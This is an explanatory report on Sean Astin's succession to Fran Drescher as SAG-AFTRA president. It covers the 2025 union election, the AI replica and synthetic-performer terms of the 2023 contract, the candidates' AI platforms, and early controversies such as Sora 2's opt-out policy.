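# Sean Astin's succession to Fran Drescher at SAG-AFTRA and his agenda on AI

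## Why did the presidency change hands, and what can a SAG-AFTRA president do about AI?

SAG-AFTRA is the American labor union for people who perform on screen, on air and on recordings. It was formed in 2012, when the Screen Actors Guild merged with the American Federation of Television and Radio Artists. It represents about 160,000 people across 25 local branches (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). Most are actors, but it also represents stunt performers, singers, dancers, voice artists and broadcast journalists. The members elect a fellow member as president every two years. In September 2025 they chose Sean Astin, who played Samwise Gamgee in the *Lord of the Rings* films, to succeed Fran Drescher, the star of the sitcom *The Nanny*.

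The union's most important agreement is the TV/theatrical contract, which covers acting in films and scripted television. The union renegotiates it about every three years with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios and streaming services. The contract in force when Astin took office ran until June 30, 2026, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A Letter From the National Executive Director* (2026), so the winner of the 2025 election would be president during the next round of talks.

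The previous round of contract talks led to an actors' strike that began in July 2023 and lasted 118 days. It was the first strike by film and television actors since 1980. Because the screenwriters were already on strike, it was also the first time since 1960 that two major Hollywood unions had struck together (Fortune, 2023). Drescher put AI and streaming at the center of the dispute, as Furman, Fauria and Ambriz (2023) reported in *Fran Drescher says A.I. and streaming mean ‘the jig is up’*.

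Three terms from that dispute need defining. A *digital replica* is a computer-made copy of an identifiable performer's voice or likeness. A studio might scan an actress on set and later use the scan to put her in a crowd scene she never shot. A *synthetic performer* is a lifelike character who copies no identifiable person, made with generative AI (software that produces new images, video, sound or text after training on large amounts of existing material). An example is a taxi driver with one line whose face and voice belong to no real person. *Informed consent* is a performer's agreement to a use of their voice or likeness after someone has told them specifically what the use is. The actress gives it if she reads a description of the crowd scene and agrees, but not if she signs a form that lets the studio do whatever it likes with her scan. Consent rules work for replicas because there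 is a particular person to ask. A synthetic performer has no such person behind it, so a union that wants to protect human jobs from synthetic performers needs a different kind of rule.

### How Drescher's presidency ended

Drescher won the presidency in 2021 as the candidate of Unite for Strength, one of the union's two main factions. She had little or no experience of union politics, and she narrowly beat the actor Matthew Modine, by 16,958 votes to 15,371 in SAG-AFTRA's count. Two years later, in the middle of the strike, she won re-election by 23,080 votes to 5,276, according to SAG-AFTRA (2023).

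On August 8, 2025, the union released the list of candidates for its next election, and Fran Drescher's name was not on it. People inside the union had known for some time that she would not run again, according to Maddaus's Variety report, *Fran Drescher Won’t Seek Another Term as SAG-AFTRA President* (2025).

A term limit did not force Drescher out after two terms, because SAG-AFTRA had none. Under the union's *Constitution* (October 16, 2021), a president serves for two years and until a successor takes over. The article on eligibility requires a candidate to be an adult, to have been an active member for 24 months and in good standing, and not to work for the union or as management. It does not cap the number of terms.

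Delegates can amend that constitution by a two-thirds vote at a convention, so they could have added a term limit when they met between October 2021 and Drescher's departure. They met in 2023 and again at a special convention in 2024 to finish the business that contract talks had interrupted. But SAG-AFTRA's *Nominations and Election Policy* (2025), which dates from March of that year and governed the election Drescher sat out, has the same conditions for national office and still no term limit.

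The coverage describes Drescher's departure as her own choice. In the Los Angeles Times article *Who's leading SAG-AFTRA next?*, Lee (2025) wrote of her "decision to not run," and the Motion Picture Association (2025), the studios' trade group, said she had announced that she would not seek another term. Some of the confusion may come from her predecessor, Gabrielle Carteris, who also declined to seek a third term (Los Angeles Times, 2021). That made two presidents in a row who left at the same point, although Carteris had by then held the office for five and a half years, longer than two full terms.

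Neither Maddaus nor TheWrap's *Fran Drescher Won’t Seek Re-Election as SAG-AFTRA President* quoted Drescher explaining why she chose to leave. The A.V. Club's *Fran Drescher isn't running for SAG-AFTRA president again* mentioned that she had film work lined up, including the sequel to *This Is Spinal Tap*, but did not give that as her reason. Reading her exit as a judgment on the strike, or on what it won for actors on AI, is therefore a guess.

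### The 2025 election

Two factions, Unite for Strength and Membership First, had fought over the union for years before Drescher. They set aside their dispute during the strike and jointly backed her in 2023 on what they called a unity ticket. Astin, who had belonged to her slate, continued the alliance under a new name, The Coalition. He ran for president on its joint slate, and the actress Michelle Hurd ran for secretary-treasurer, the union's senior financial officer.

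Astin was by then an insider, though a fairly recent one. He had joined the union as a child in 1981, but his volunteer work in it began in 2021, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Sean Astin* (2026), a biography filed for a congressional hearing. He then sat on the national board, the Los Angeles local board and five negotiating committees, including the one that bargained over the TV/theatrical contract during the 2023 strike. In that year's Los Angeles board election he received 7,019 votes, on about two-thirds of the ballots returned (SAG-AFTRA, 2023). His mother, the actress Patty Duke, had been president of the Screen Actors Guild from 1985 to 1988.

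Astin's opponent, Chuck Slavin, sat on the union's New England board. He had run for national secretary-treasurer in 2017 and 2019, taking 7.88% and 7.28% of the vote, and in 2023 he supported Drescher's challenger, Maya Gilbert-Dunbar. In 2025 he ran as an independent, as did Peter Antico, the secretary-treasurer candidate who campaigned with him. Slavin told Erie News Now (2025) that the union needed reform and that he did not expect "the political parties" inside it to deliver any.

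In the count on September 12, 2025, Astin received 16,143 votes (79.25%) and Slavin 4,228 (20.75%), according to Bleeding Cool's *SAG-AFTRA Elects Astin as President; Hurd as Secretary-Treasurer*. Astin's running mate, Hurd, won the secretary-treasurer race with just under 65%. Some three thousand people who voted for Astin evidently did not vote for Hurd, so part of Astin's margin came from support for him personally.

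Turnout was 17.34%, down from 22.84% in 2023, according to Newser's *Actors Union Elects Sean Astin* (2025). Only members with up-to-date dues could vote, and LaborPress' *Sean Astin Elected SAG-AFTRA President* put their number at a little over 117,000. Astin's 16,143 votes came from about 13.8% of those eligible members.

The same calculation gives a similar or lower figure for three of the four previous elections and a clearly higher one only for Drescher's 2023 victory, so the low figure is not unusual. The table applies the calculation to the tallies already mentioned and to those in SAG-AFTRA (2017) and SAG-AFTRA (2019) for Carteris's two victories.

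| Year | Winner | Eligible voters | Turnout | Winner's share of votes cast | Winner's share of eligible voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Carteris | 144,135 | 20.1% | 50.9% | 10.2% |
| 2019 | Carteris | 145,692 | 21.2% | 44.1% | 9.3% |
| 2021 | Drescher | 122,154 | 26.5% | 52.5% | 13.9% |
| 2023 | Drescher | 124,477 | 22.8% | 81.4% | 18.5% |
| 2025 | Astin | about 117,000 | 17.3% | 79.3% | 13.8% |

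Astin's election had the lowest turnout of the five, but he won votes from about the same share of eligible members as Drescher did in 2021, when she faced a serious opponent. Carteris had four rivals each time, which held her share down. The fall from 2023 is also less alarming than it looks, because members voted that year during a strike, which gave them an unusual reason to care who ran the union.

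The result shows that Astin had broad support among members who voted, and that the organized opposition was small. Slavin's share of the vote was slightly larger than Gilbert-Dunbar's had been two years earlier, but he received about a thousand fewer votes. The views of the five-sixths of the electorate who didn't vote are harder to judge, because they may be content, fed up, or no longer acting.

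The election is even weaker evidence of what members wanted on AI. Both campaigns promised protection against generative AI, along with better health and pension benefits and better streaming residuals (the further payments performers get when a production is shown again or on another service), so a voter who cared only about AI could have picked either man. The election only offered a choice between the governing alliance and Slavin, an outsider who thought it had failed, and Slavin lost badly. He was still criticizing the union in November 2026, after it had begun dropping members who were 18 months behind on their dues. He told Variety that the union was in "a full-blown crisis of confidence," a remark repeated in The A.V. Club's *SAG-AFTRA reportedly drops thousands of entertainers*. He listed inadequate AI protections among the causes.

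### What the office can do

A SAG-AFTRA president is highly visible but has little formal power. Under the union's constitution, the president is the chief elected officer and chief spokesperson, presides over the National Board and the convention, and represents the union in other organizations. The president must also carry out policies that the board and the convention set. The president has one vote on the board, which has up to 80 members. Some other members have more than one vote because their votes are weighted by the size of the local branches they represent.

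If a president wants the TV/theatrical contract to make studios pay a fee each time they use a synthetic performer, a committee on wages and working conditions first has to write the fee into the union's proposals, and the National Board has to approve them. A negotiating committee, which the board also appoints, then takes the proposals to the AMPTP. If the studios refuse, the board, not the president, can call a strike, but only after at least 75% of the affected members who vote have authorized one. If the studios accept, the board has to approve the whole agreement, and then a majority of the affected members who vote has to ratify it. The fee could drop out at any of these stages, most obviously in bargaining, where negotiators trade one demand for another.

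The board also sets the union's agenda on legislation, so a president who urges Congress to pass an AI bill is speaking for a position that the board controls. Elected delegates from the locals meet every two years at a convention, whose decisions bind both the board and the officers. At the October 2025 convention, a month into Astin's term, delegates debated 22 resolutions written by members and passed 17, according to SAG-AFTRA (2025).

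The president still has influence. The president proposes committee members, subject to the board's approval, can call a special board meeting at any time, and takes part in bargaining. In a letter to members in her last year, Drescher (2025) wrote that the president and the executive director were both "in the rooms where it happens." Astin went into the 2026 talks as national chair of the negotiating committee. Being chief spokesperson also helps on AI, because the union wants new laws as well as new contract terms and needs the public to care. At its June 2026 convention, the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, elected Astin a vice president on its executive council. SAG-AFTRA's delegates there spoke for resolutions on global AI standards and on the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that would give people rights over AI-made copies of their own voice and likeness, according to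 the union's *Summer 2026* (2026).

A paid official leads the bargaining. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, a longtime union executive, was national executive director and chief negotiator under Drescher, including during the 2023 strike, and kept both posts when Astin took over. The board can hire or dismiss him, but the president cannot do so alone. He has also been the union's main strategist on AI. SAG-AFTRA's *National Executive Director & Chief Negotiator Duncan Crabtree-Ireland Presents A.I. Report* describes a meeting during Drescher's presidency at which he presented the union's entire AI strategy to the board, including contract bargaining, legislation and member outreach. He gave the AI presentation again at the October 2025 convention under Astin, who called it "comprehensive and farsighted."

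The election replaced the union's president but not its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland. That alone suggests continuity on AI, whatever the candidates promised. *Duncan Crabtree-Ireland Promoted to SAG-AFTRA CEO With 4-Year Contract Extension* (Fuster, 2026) reports that on October 24, 2026, 98% of the board voted to make him chief executive, and that he remains chief negotiator. His contract runs through 2032, while Astin's term ends in 2027. Astin welcomed the decision and praised him as an executive who had "led our union at the bargaining table."

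## How was Drescher's record on AI judged when she left?

Most of the detailed judgments of Drescher's record on AI date from late 2023, when members were voting on the contract that ended the strike. When she left office in September 2025, people mostly praised her for holding the union together, and few discussed her gains on AI. The 2023 contract is still the main basis for judging her AI record, because the union had no AI protections before it. Chiriguayo, in *Inside the SAG-AFTRA’s contract’s AI language*, quoted the chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, describing the AI protections in the old contract as a "blank page."

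### The AI terms of the 2023 contract

The most detailed rules cover replicas that a studio makes with the performer's participation, usually by scanning the performer. SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) set out these rules for members before they voted. The studio must give 48 hours' notice of a scan and get the performer's consent in a separately signed clause. To use the replica in the same film, it must also provide a "reasonably specific description" of the use. It then pays the performer for the days they would have needed to act the scenes in person, plus any residuals.

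These rules have gaps. The studio estimates the number of days, though it must do so in good faith and by objective criteria. The studio needs no consent if the footage stays "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded." Performers on flat deals above a set sum ($65,000 for a feature film, later $80,000) get no extra pay for the use of a replica. Similar consent rules apply when a studio digitally alters a recorded performance, except for dubbing and ordinary post-production work such as changes to timing, pitch or wardrobe.

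If the studio wants to use the replica in a different film, it has to ask again at that point and negotiate a fee no lower than an actor's minimum daily rate. It can ask in advance only if it names and describes the other projects, such as the rest of a trilogy, and also employs the performer in them. Consent continues after death unless the performer limited it. If a dead performer never gave consent, their representative can give it, or the union can if nobody can find a representative.

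A studio could also build a replica from existing material, such as an actor's old films, and use it in a film the actor isn't otherwise involved in. The contract requires the actor's consent for this too, but sets no minimum fee, so the actor has to negotiate the payment. Studios don't need consent where the First Amendment would protect the use, as it might in satire or a biographical film.

Background actors had the most to fear from scanning. According to the Authors Guild, a writers' organization, the studios had wanted to scan them, pay them for half a day and then use the replicas for any purpose, including training AI. The final terms were much better for background actors. They got the same notice and consent rules as other performers, and studios cannot use replicas to fill the background jobs that the contract requires them to give to people.

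Suppose a studio hires a woman for one day as a diner in a restaurant scene and scans her that day. She gets no extra pay for the scan because it is part of her working day. If the studio had called her in on a separate day to be scanned, it would owe her a day's pay. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, the studio can use her replica in a street scene in the same film for no further fee if she consents and the purpose isn't to avoid hiring her again. If it gives the replica a principal role, it must pay her as a principal performer for the days that role would have taken.

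A year later, the studio wants to put the same scan into a stadium crowd in another film. Her earlier consent doesn't cover this, because a background actor must consent to use in another film at the time of that use. The studio must find her, describe the stadium scene and negotiate a fee no lower than the daily minimum for background actors. She can refuse. But the studio still owns the scan, according to SAG-AFTRA's 2024 member bulletin *A.I. Digital Replicas*, and the contract has no rules on how securely the studio must store it. The studio could also avoid asking her by generating a spectator who resembles no real person.

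The rules on synthetic performers are much weaker. If a studio uses one in a human role that would otherwise have gone to a performer under the contract, it must notify the union and let the union bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any." The union can ask for money but cannot veto the use. If a studio breaks the rule, an arbitrator can award damages but cannot order the studio to remove the character. The definition of a synthetic performer also excludes non-human characters and any character with a human actor's voice. An actor has a say only if the studio prompts an AI system with the actor's name and a facial feature, such as the eyes, and that feature is recognizably the actor's in the result.

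The contract did not settle whether studios could train AI on past performances. The studios agreed only to meet the union regularly to discuss "remuneration, if any," for that use. Performers gained no right to refuse it or to be paid for it. Each studio also agreed to meet the union confidentially twice a year to discuss its use of generative AI.

### The ratification vote

The negotiating committee recommended the deal unanimously, and 86% of the national board approved it. On December 5, 2023, members ratified it by 78.33% to 21.67%, on a turnout of 38.15%, according to SAG-AFTRA (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that all 145,000 members could vote, although only about 60,000 of them had been on strike and worked under the contract. At that turnout, roughly 43,000 members voted in favor and 12,000 against.

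This was a clear win for Drescher, but it is weak evidence of what members thought of the AI terms. They were voting on a whole package, including a 7% pay rise and a new streaming bonus, and rejecting it would have reopened a dispute that had already kept them out of work for months. Some members probably voted yes despite disliking the AI terms, and anger about something else may have led others to vote no. Opposition was still higher than in 2026, when more than 90% of voters approved the next contract on a turnout of about 19%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

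### Video games and legislation

Drescher's union also struck over AI in video games, beginning on July 26, 2024, when the two sides were still far apart on AI protections, according to SAG-AFTRA. The strike lasted 11 months, and the contract took nearly three years in all to secure, according to The Star's *Video game performers approve contract to officially end nearly yearlong strike* (2025). The agreement covers voice acting, motion capture and stunts for companies including Activision, Electronic Arts and Disney, according to Frankfurt Kurnit (2025), a law firm. Members approved it with 95.04% of the vote in July 2025, two months before Drescher left. It raised pay by 15.17% immediately, with three further raises of 3%, according to Graphic Policy's *SAG-AFTRA Members Approve the 2025 Video Game Agreement* (2025).

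The new agreement requires game companies to disclose their use of digital replicas and get consent for it. It also lets performers suspend their consent during a strike, which stops companies from generating new material with their replicas, according to PocketGamer.biz. Film and television actors did not win that right in 2023. Under their contract, a studio could still use an actor's replica during a strike if the actor had consented to that use before the strike began.

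Drescher can claim only part of the credit for the video game deal. The board had given Crabtree-Ireland the power to call the strike, with the advice and consent of the video game negotiating committee. Drescher praised that committee's chair, Sarah Elmaleh, for her leadership through three years of bargaining.

A union contract binds only the employers who sign it, so the union also sought legislation. In March 2025 it sponsored California's AB 412, which would make AI developers disclose more about the copyrighted material they train on, according to SAG-AFTRA's *All News* (2025). The 2023 contract had left the question of training open. On April 9, Drescher spoke in Washington when senators reintroduced the NO FAKES Act, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Keeping Tech in Check* (2025). Neither bill had become law that spring.

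### The criticism in 2023 and the negotiators' reply

The best-known critic of the 2023 terms was Justine Bateman, a filmmaker and former actress who had advised the union on AI during the talks. She objected most to the terms on synthetic performers. Chiriguayo quoted her as saying that the writers' and directors' unions had won contract language defining a writer or a director as a human being, and that she had advised SAG-AFTRA to get the same for performers who play human characters. The union did not get that language. TheWrap's *Justine Bateman Slams SAG-AFTRA Deal’s AI Provisions* quoted her as saying that actors should approve the deal only "if they don't want to work anymore." She also compared it to letting studios use non-union actors, according to Hyperallergic's *AI Protections Prove Polarizing Among SAG Members*.

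Her prediction was extreme, but she was right about the gap in the contract. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) also described studios' ability to create synthetic performers as a key area the deal had not addressed, apart from duties to notify and bargain.

Crabtree-Ireland did not claim that the union could block synthetic performers. He said that no other union had won a ban on AI either, as Chiriguayo reported, and that SAG-AFTRA would at least know when studios were using synthetic performers and have the right to bargain. In a March 2024 talk that SAG-AFTRA released as a podcast, he added that the studios had seemed more interested in using replicas to streamline production than in replacing whole performances. He said the union should therefore focus mainly on consent and pay for replicas during the contract. This approach assumed that synthetic performers would not take many jobs before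 the next round of talks.

Shaan Sharma, a member of the national board who voted against the deal, attacked its consent rules. "Consent at the time of employment isn't consent," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections*. "It's coercion." He feared that studios would refuse to hire actors who would not agree to a replica. Crabtree-Ireland's answer, which Chiriguayo also quoted, was that an actor who already has the job can say no and still get paid. That does not help an actor whom the studio asks before hiring, which was Sharma's concern, and the deal lets a studio ask for consent in the employment contract. Sharma's objection is weaker when a studio wants to reuse a scan in another film, because it usually cannot ask until the actor has been paid for the first job.

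Other members complained that too much depended on the studios' judgment of what counted as "reasonably specific," and that they had to vote based on a summary because the full contract was not available. The union's negotiators replied that releasing a summary first was normal, and Sharma himself explained that union and studio staff needed time to agree on the final wording.

Drescher's general reply was that a first contract on AI did not have to be complete. "If there's no language on the page, there's nowhere to start to build," she said at a Washington Post event in November 2023, and she dismissed the critics as inevitable "naysayers." The union made the same case to members in its *Instagram Live Q & A on AI*, calling the terms a "starting point" and a framework to build on in the next talks, two and a half years later. Crabtree-Ireland argued that a longer strike would have won nothing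 more on AI because the union had already used all its leverage, a claim nobody can test now.

The video game agreement is some evidence that the union could build on the 2023 language, since it gave performers a right to suspend consent that film actors lacked. But they won that right from a different group of employers and after 11 months on strike, so the earlier language was clearly not enough by itself. The 2023 terms did not come up for renegotiation until 2026, after Drescher had left.

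### Verdicts at the handover

The studios' public tone had changed by the time Drescher stepped down. In November 2023, studio executives who had negotiated with her complained that she had prolonged the strike while she enjoyed the attention, according to Free Malaysia Today's *From ‘Nanny’ to negotiator, Fran Drescher is labour hero* (2023). On August 8, 2025, Charles Rivkin, the head of the Motion Picture Association, called her "a great friend and a powerful partner" and praised her "outstanding legacy." His statement did not mention AI. It is also weak evidence of the studios' real opinion of her, since a trade group has reason to praise a departing union president when it will soon have to deal with her successor.

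The press was more specific. The same day, Maddaus wrote that Drescher had set out to unite a union divided by factions and had largely succeeded, partly by taking it on strike. The A.V. Club described her as the "very vocal face" of performers speaking out about AI. That is praise for her campaigning, and it leaves open how good the contract was.

On September 12, the day Astin won, Lee (2025) wrote in *‘Lord of the Rings’ star Sean Astin elected SAG-AFTRA president* that the union had secured AI protections under Drescher, but that some actors felt the contract did not go far enough and hoped for more in the next talks. Chuck Slavin, the losing candidate, was among the dissatisfied. The disagreement of 2023 had not been settled when Drescher left, though by then it was mostly about what to ask for next.

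### Later assessments, and Drescher's own

Drescher has described her AI record as a beginning. When members ratified the 2023 contract, she said it gave the union its "first-ever protections" on AI, according to TVLine's *SAG-AFTRA Ratifies New Deal With Studios, Formally Ending Strike*. About a year after the strike, she was still calling AI a "huge threat," as Backstage's *Fran Drescher Gives Advice to Aspiring Union Members* reported. In July 2025, she said of the video game deal that "progress is the name of the game." After leaving office, she talked more about the personal risk. She told People magazine that she had gone up against "the kings of our industry" and had feared she might never work again, according to Fox News' *Fran Drescher described why she believes 'The Nanny' still resonates with fans*.

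In February 2026, as he prepared for his own talks with the studios, Astin praised Drescher for making sure all the union's factions got a hearing, which she used to call the "secret sauce." He said the results were clear to every member, according to the Associated Press' *Sean Astin's takes on the threat of AI, Fran Drescher* (2026). He had sat on her negotiating committee in 2023, so he was partly judging his own work. He did not say whether the AI terms she won were good enough. He separately described AI as a danger that the negotiators had seen before most members did, and said it had "only gotten, from a labor perspective, graver."

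## What did Astin and Slavin promise on AI?

AI was one of many issues in the 2025 campaign. When Astin announced his candidacy, he told The Hollywood Reporter that his slate would focus on strong contracts, health care reform, AI protections, residuals, safe working conditions and the needs of the union's 25 locals. Celebitchy's *Sean Astin is running for SAG-AFTRA president* (2025) reprinted the interview. Slavin put more weight on benefits. In Erie News Now's *SAG-AFTRA 2025 Elections Underway* (2025), he said that 90% of members were not earning a pension and health coverage, and called for better residuals and AI protections. Two days before voting closed, Lee's *At SAG-AFTRA, a tough role awaits next leader* (2025) listed AI among actors' main anxieties, along with the cost of health care and the loss of film work to other places.

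Neither man mentioned AI in his candidate statement two years earlier. Astin's statement in SAG-AFTRA's *Voter’s Guide and Voting Instructions for the 2023 Los Angeles Local Election* (2023) covered his committee work and his wish to reform how the union governs itself. Slavin, then running for president of the New England local, wrote about jobs and film tax incentives in SAG-AFTRA's *Voter’s Guide and Voting Instructions for the 2023 New England Local Election* (2023). Other candidates in both guides mentioned AI, but the statements were very short, so the omission doesn't prove that either man was indifferent to it.

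### Astin's position

Astin told Lee that he would push for more AI protections in the next contract. He reportedly told the Los Angeles Times that the 2023 terms were a floor to build on. Drescher had defended them in much the same way.

Some members had rejected that argument before the 2023 deal. In July 2023, more than a thousand signed a letter to the union's leaders, quoted in Bounding Into Comics' *Over 1,000 SAG-AFTRA Members Call On Union Leaders To Push Back* (2023), saying that members could not afford "halfway gains" on AI in the hope of getting more three years later. They also wanted good pay whenever a company trained AI on their work. The disagreement is about whether the union can raise a floor before studios change how they make films. If the jobs have gone by the time the contract comes up again, the floor is much less useful.

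Astin also discussed AI in a recorded campaign interview with the political podcasters Mike Nellis and Stefan Smith. In the notes to the recording, *Sean Astin on Why He's Running for SAG-AFTRA President*, Nellis credited him with a "visionary case for ethical boundaries before collaborating with AI." Nellis may have been flattering his guest, but his description fits a candidate who wanted to set conditions on AI rather than keep it out of film altogether.

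His most specific idea was watermarking. He reportedly hoped it could help actors get paid when companies train AI models on their likenesses.

A digital watermark is a pattern that software hides in a file. In a video, it might be tiny changes to the brightness of thousands of pixels in each frame. Viewers don't notice the changes, but a detector with the key can find the pattern, often even after someone has compressed or cropped the video. The pattern can carry a short code that identifies a studio, film or performer. A related method stores a signed record of the file's origin with the file, but that record is easier to lose because a screen recording doesn't copy it.

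Watermarks could help track digital replicas. Suppose a studio makes a replica of an actor and marks every shot of it with a code that identifies the actor. If one of those shots turns up in a different film, the union can detect the code and ask whether the actor agreed to the use and was paid for it. This only works if the maker of the replica adds the watermark, and someone making an unauthorized deepfake has no reason to do so.

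Training is a harder problem. If an AI developer copies a marked film, the copy contains the mark, and anyone who can search the developer's training files can find it. Outsiders usually can't search those files and see only the finished model and the clips it produces. Training adjusts a very large number of values so that the model gets better at producing video like its examples, rather than storing each film as a file that someone could later extract. A new clip normally draws on patterns from many of those examples, so an ordinary watermark from one film is unlikely to survive into the output. A watermark that the AI company adds to the output can show which model made the clip, but not which films the model learned from.

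As a partial way around this, researchers have designed marks that leave a statistical trace in a model trained on them, so that someone can test for the trace without seeing the training files. But the trace gets fainter as the marked files become a smaller share of the training data, and one actor's films would be a very small share. Copies of older films already in circulation carry no such mark. Actors also don't usually own the films they appear in, so they would need the studios to add the marks.

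Even a perfect watermark would only supply evidence. Actors would still need a right to payment, and in 2023 the studios had agreed only to discuss payment for training. AB 412, the California disclosure bill that the union was sponsoring, addressed the evidence problem more directly. Astin's hope was reasonable for replicas, but for training, a watermark could help check whether a developer's disclosures were complete, not replace them.

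### Slavin's position

Slavin's views are easier to trace because he had been making detailed demands on AI for a year before the election. He published them in press releases from Union Member News, whose website Drescher's opponents had used in the 2023 campaign.

In EIN Presswire's *Slavin Calls for Improved A.I. Monetization and Protection in Future SAG-AFTRA Negotiating* (2024), Slavin argued that the union had wasted a strong position in the 2023 talks. He said actors already had profit-sharing agreements with the studios, unlike people in other arts, and the union could have built on them to win licensing agreements for AI training data. He thought these would have earned members more money. A year later he reportedly put it more bluntly, saying the union had given in too early on AI. Union leaders had told the Los Angeles Times in 2023 that they had won "the best possible deal."

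The licensing idea has some logic, because studios already have to know who performed in each film to pay residuals, and the same records could decide who gets a share of a license fee. No one would need a watermark, because the studio would know which films it had licensed. But the sums might be small. In a hypothetical deal where a studio licenses 1,000 films to an AI company for $10 million and passes 10% of that to performers, each film would bring in $1,000 for its cast, or $20 each for a cast of 50. Whether licensing was worth having would depend on the size of the fee and the performers' share, and Slavin gave no figure for either. A license would also pay actors for helping to train a model that might later replace them.

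He doesn't seem to have decided how far to accept that trade. The same press release calls for more income from AI and also for unionists to make their "final stand" against AI's "assault and invasion" on members' likenesses. By September 2025 he sounded more accommodating, telling Erie News Now that members needed "to find ways to go with technology, but also earning a living."

Slavin's demands on data security were more distinctive. He wanted the union to set rules for storing performers' scans, and to get a full list of the companies with access to members' data before it approved any AI project. This was a real gap in the 2023 contract. He recognized that a studio might not know every company involved, because an editor could run footage through an outside tool without telling anyone, and the list would then miss that tool. The union would also need limits on which tools editors could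 use and a way to check that they were followed, especially since Slavin thought it a mistake to rely on companies to report their own breaches.

In March 2025, Slavin and Erik Nicolaisen, a member from Portland, urged the National Board to act quickly on a resolution they had sponsored calling for transparency about the use of AI in entertainment. They reported in EIN Presswire's *SAG-AFTRA Members Urge Swift Action on AI/GAI Disclosure* (2025) that convention delegates had approved it overwhelmingly. Slavin added that the last contract had left members vulnerable by "skimping on data protections and AI oversight." The resolution is better evidence of what members wanted than anything else in his platform, because delegates who did not necessarily support him voted for it. Their approval didn't settle what a studio would have to disclose, or to whom.

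Slavin, who worked as a background actor himself, also reportedly wanted the union to explore residuals or royalties for background actors whom studios had scanned. The 2023 terms gave such an actor at most a single fee for each further film that used her replica. A royalty would keep paying her for as long as the film or the scan earned money.

One objection is that background actors don't normally receive residuals even when they appear in person, so a scanned extra would do better than one who spent the day on set. Slavin could answer that the extra on set gets another day's pay each time a production needs her back, while a scan lets the studio skip those days. Continuing payments would make up for some of the lost work and reduce the savings that make replicas attractive to studios. But nobody would be owed a royalty if the studio filled the crowd with synthetic performers instead, and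 making only replicas more expensive could push studios to do that.

### The argument over a strike vote

The two men differed most clearly over how to bargain. Slavin told Lee that, if elected, he would call a strike authorization vote before meeting the studios, to give the union more leverage. Such a vote only lets the National Board call a strike later if talks fail. Astin told Lee that a strike was "the tool of last resort" and that he had "a very good feeling" about the talks, because both sides had an interest in a good deal. He also reportedly cited his skill at resolving conflict as a reason to elect him.

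Lee described Astin's strategy as the more moderate one. But Slavin's plan was what the union had done in 2023, when Drescher was president and Astin was on the negotiating committee. That committee agreed unanimously that a strike authorization would give the union "maximum bargaining leverage," and the board then voted unanimously to recommend one, according to SAG-AFTRA (2023). The union cited AI to win support for it, telling members in *Strike authorization have you voted* (2023), "As AI becomes increasingly powerful, we must protect our profession." Voting closed on June 5, two days before talks opened. Nearly 65,000 members voted, a turnout of 47.69%, and 97.91% of them authorized a strike, according to SAG-AFTRA (2023).

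Matt Bush, who was running for the Los Angeles board on Drescher's own slate, claimed that the leadership had needed a push. He wrote in his 2023 election statement that he had sensed "timidness" before the talks and had organized members to press the board for the vote. He had an obvious reason to take credit, but his statement suggests that support for an early vote went well beyond the independents around Slavin.

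The 2023 vote complicates Slavin's case for an early strike authorization vote. It gave the union nearly everything such a vote can give, but the studios still did not offer acceptable terms before the contract expired. The union then went on strike and came back with AI terms that Slavin considered too weak. An early vote was therefore not enough to win what he wanted, though it may have helped, since the studios might have offered even less to a union that had not shown it could strike. If Slavin thought the union had still given in too early, his main disagreement with Drescher was about how long to hold out, and a vote before the talks would not have settled that.

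Conditions had also changed since 2023, when the screenwriters were already on strike as actors voted. The union told its members then that both the turnout and the number of yes votes would be "key to demonstrating our resolve." By 2025, Lee was reporting that the industry had not fully recovered from the strike, and many members might have been unwilling to risk another. If a president had called for an early vote and turnout had been low, the studios would have seen how weak the threat was. Slavin could not have called the vote without the board in any case.

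Astin's remark about last resorts did not rule out an early strike authorization vote, since someone can hope never to strike and still want the power to do it. He had also founded and led the Los Angeles local's strike preparedness committee. But he did not promise to seek that authorization before the talks.

### What the platforms left open

Astin and Slavin had fairly similar aims. Both wanted stronger AI terms than those of 2023 and a way for performers to earn money from AI training. Slavin went further on data security and background actors, but nothing in Astin's statements conflicts with either demand. On AI, the candidates differed mainly in how they judged the 2023 deal and in how they would negotiate, with one promising an early strike vote and the other stressing agreement.

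The largest gap in both platforms concerned synthetic performers. Like consent rules, watermarks, licenses and royalties only help when a company has used a real person's face, voice or work. In the statements described here, neither man proposed banning synthetic performers, limiting their number or charging a fee for their use. Neither asked for the right, which video game performers had just won, to suspend consent to replicas during a strike. That right would have strengthened any strike threat.

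Astin and Slavin were also vague about money and priorities. Neither gave a rate for training payments or said whether they would cover films that companies had already used for training. Neither named an AI demand he would strike over, or one he would give up for better health benefits. Candidates have good reasons to avoid such commitments, since studios also read the interviews and would learn which demands the union might trade away. But the lack of detail left members with little to hold the winner to on AI beyond a general promise to get more than Drescher had.

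## What did Astin do about AI in office, and what did the 2026 contract deliver?

Two controversies over AI broke out within a month of Astin's election. In one, promoters at the Zurich Summit, a film industry conference, unveiled a synthetic performer named Tilly Norwood in September 2025, billing it as an AI "actress" and presenting it as talent to sign. Actors' unions in the United States, Canada and Britain said they would not welcome it as a member. Astin reportedly called synthetic creations "an absolute threat" and planned to raise the matter with talent agents, who could pitch Norwood for the same parts as their human clients if they signed it.

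The second controversy was over Sora 2, a video generator that OpenAI released on September 30. OpenAI let users make videos with copyrighted characters unless the owners told it to stop. Under this opt-out arrangement, an owner who had never heard of the tool had in effect agreed to it. On October 9, Astin and Crabtree-Ireland sent members a joint memo, which TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's Sean Astin Condemns Sora 2's 'Opt-Out' Copyright Model* quoted at length. "Opt-out isn't consent — let alone informed consent," they wrote. They wanted opt-in, where a company must get permission first.

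The memo also praised Sora 2's "cameo" function, which let users make replicas of themselves and choose whether others could use them. This fits Astin's position as a candidate, which was to put conditions on AI rather than ban it.

The studios' trade group and the talent agency CAA also attacked Sora 2 that week. But studios usually own the copyright in films, so an opt-in rule that covered only copyright would let a studio license an actor's performances without asking the actor. The memo therefore also asked for consent to the use of a person's image, likeness and voice. OpenAI could not settle that issue for film actors, because it depended on their contract with the studios.

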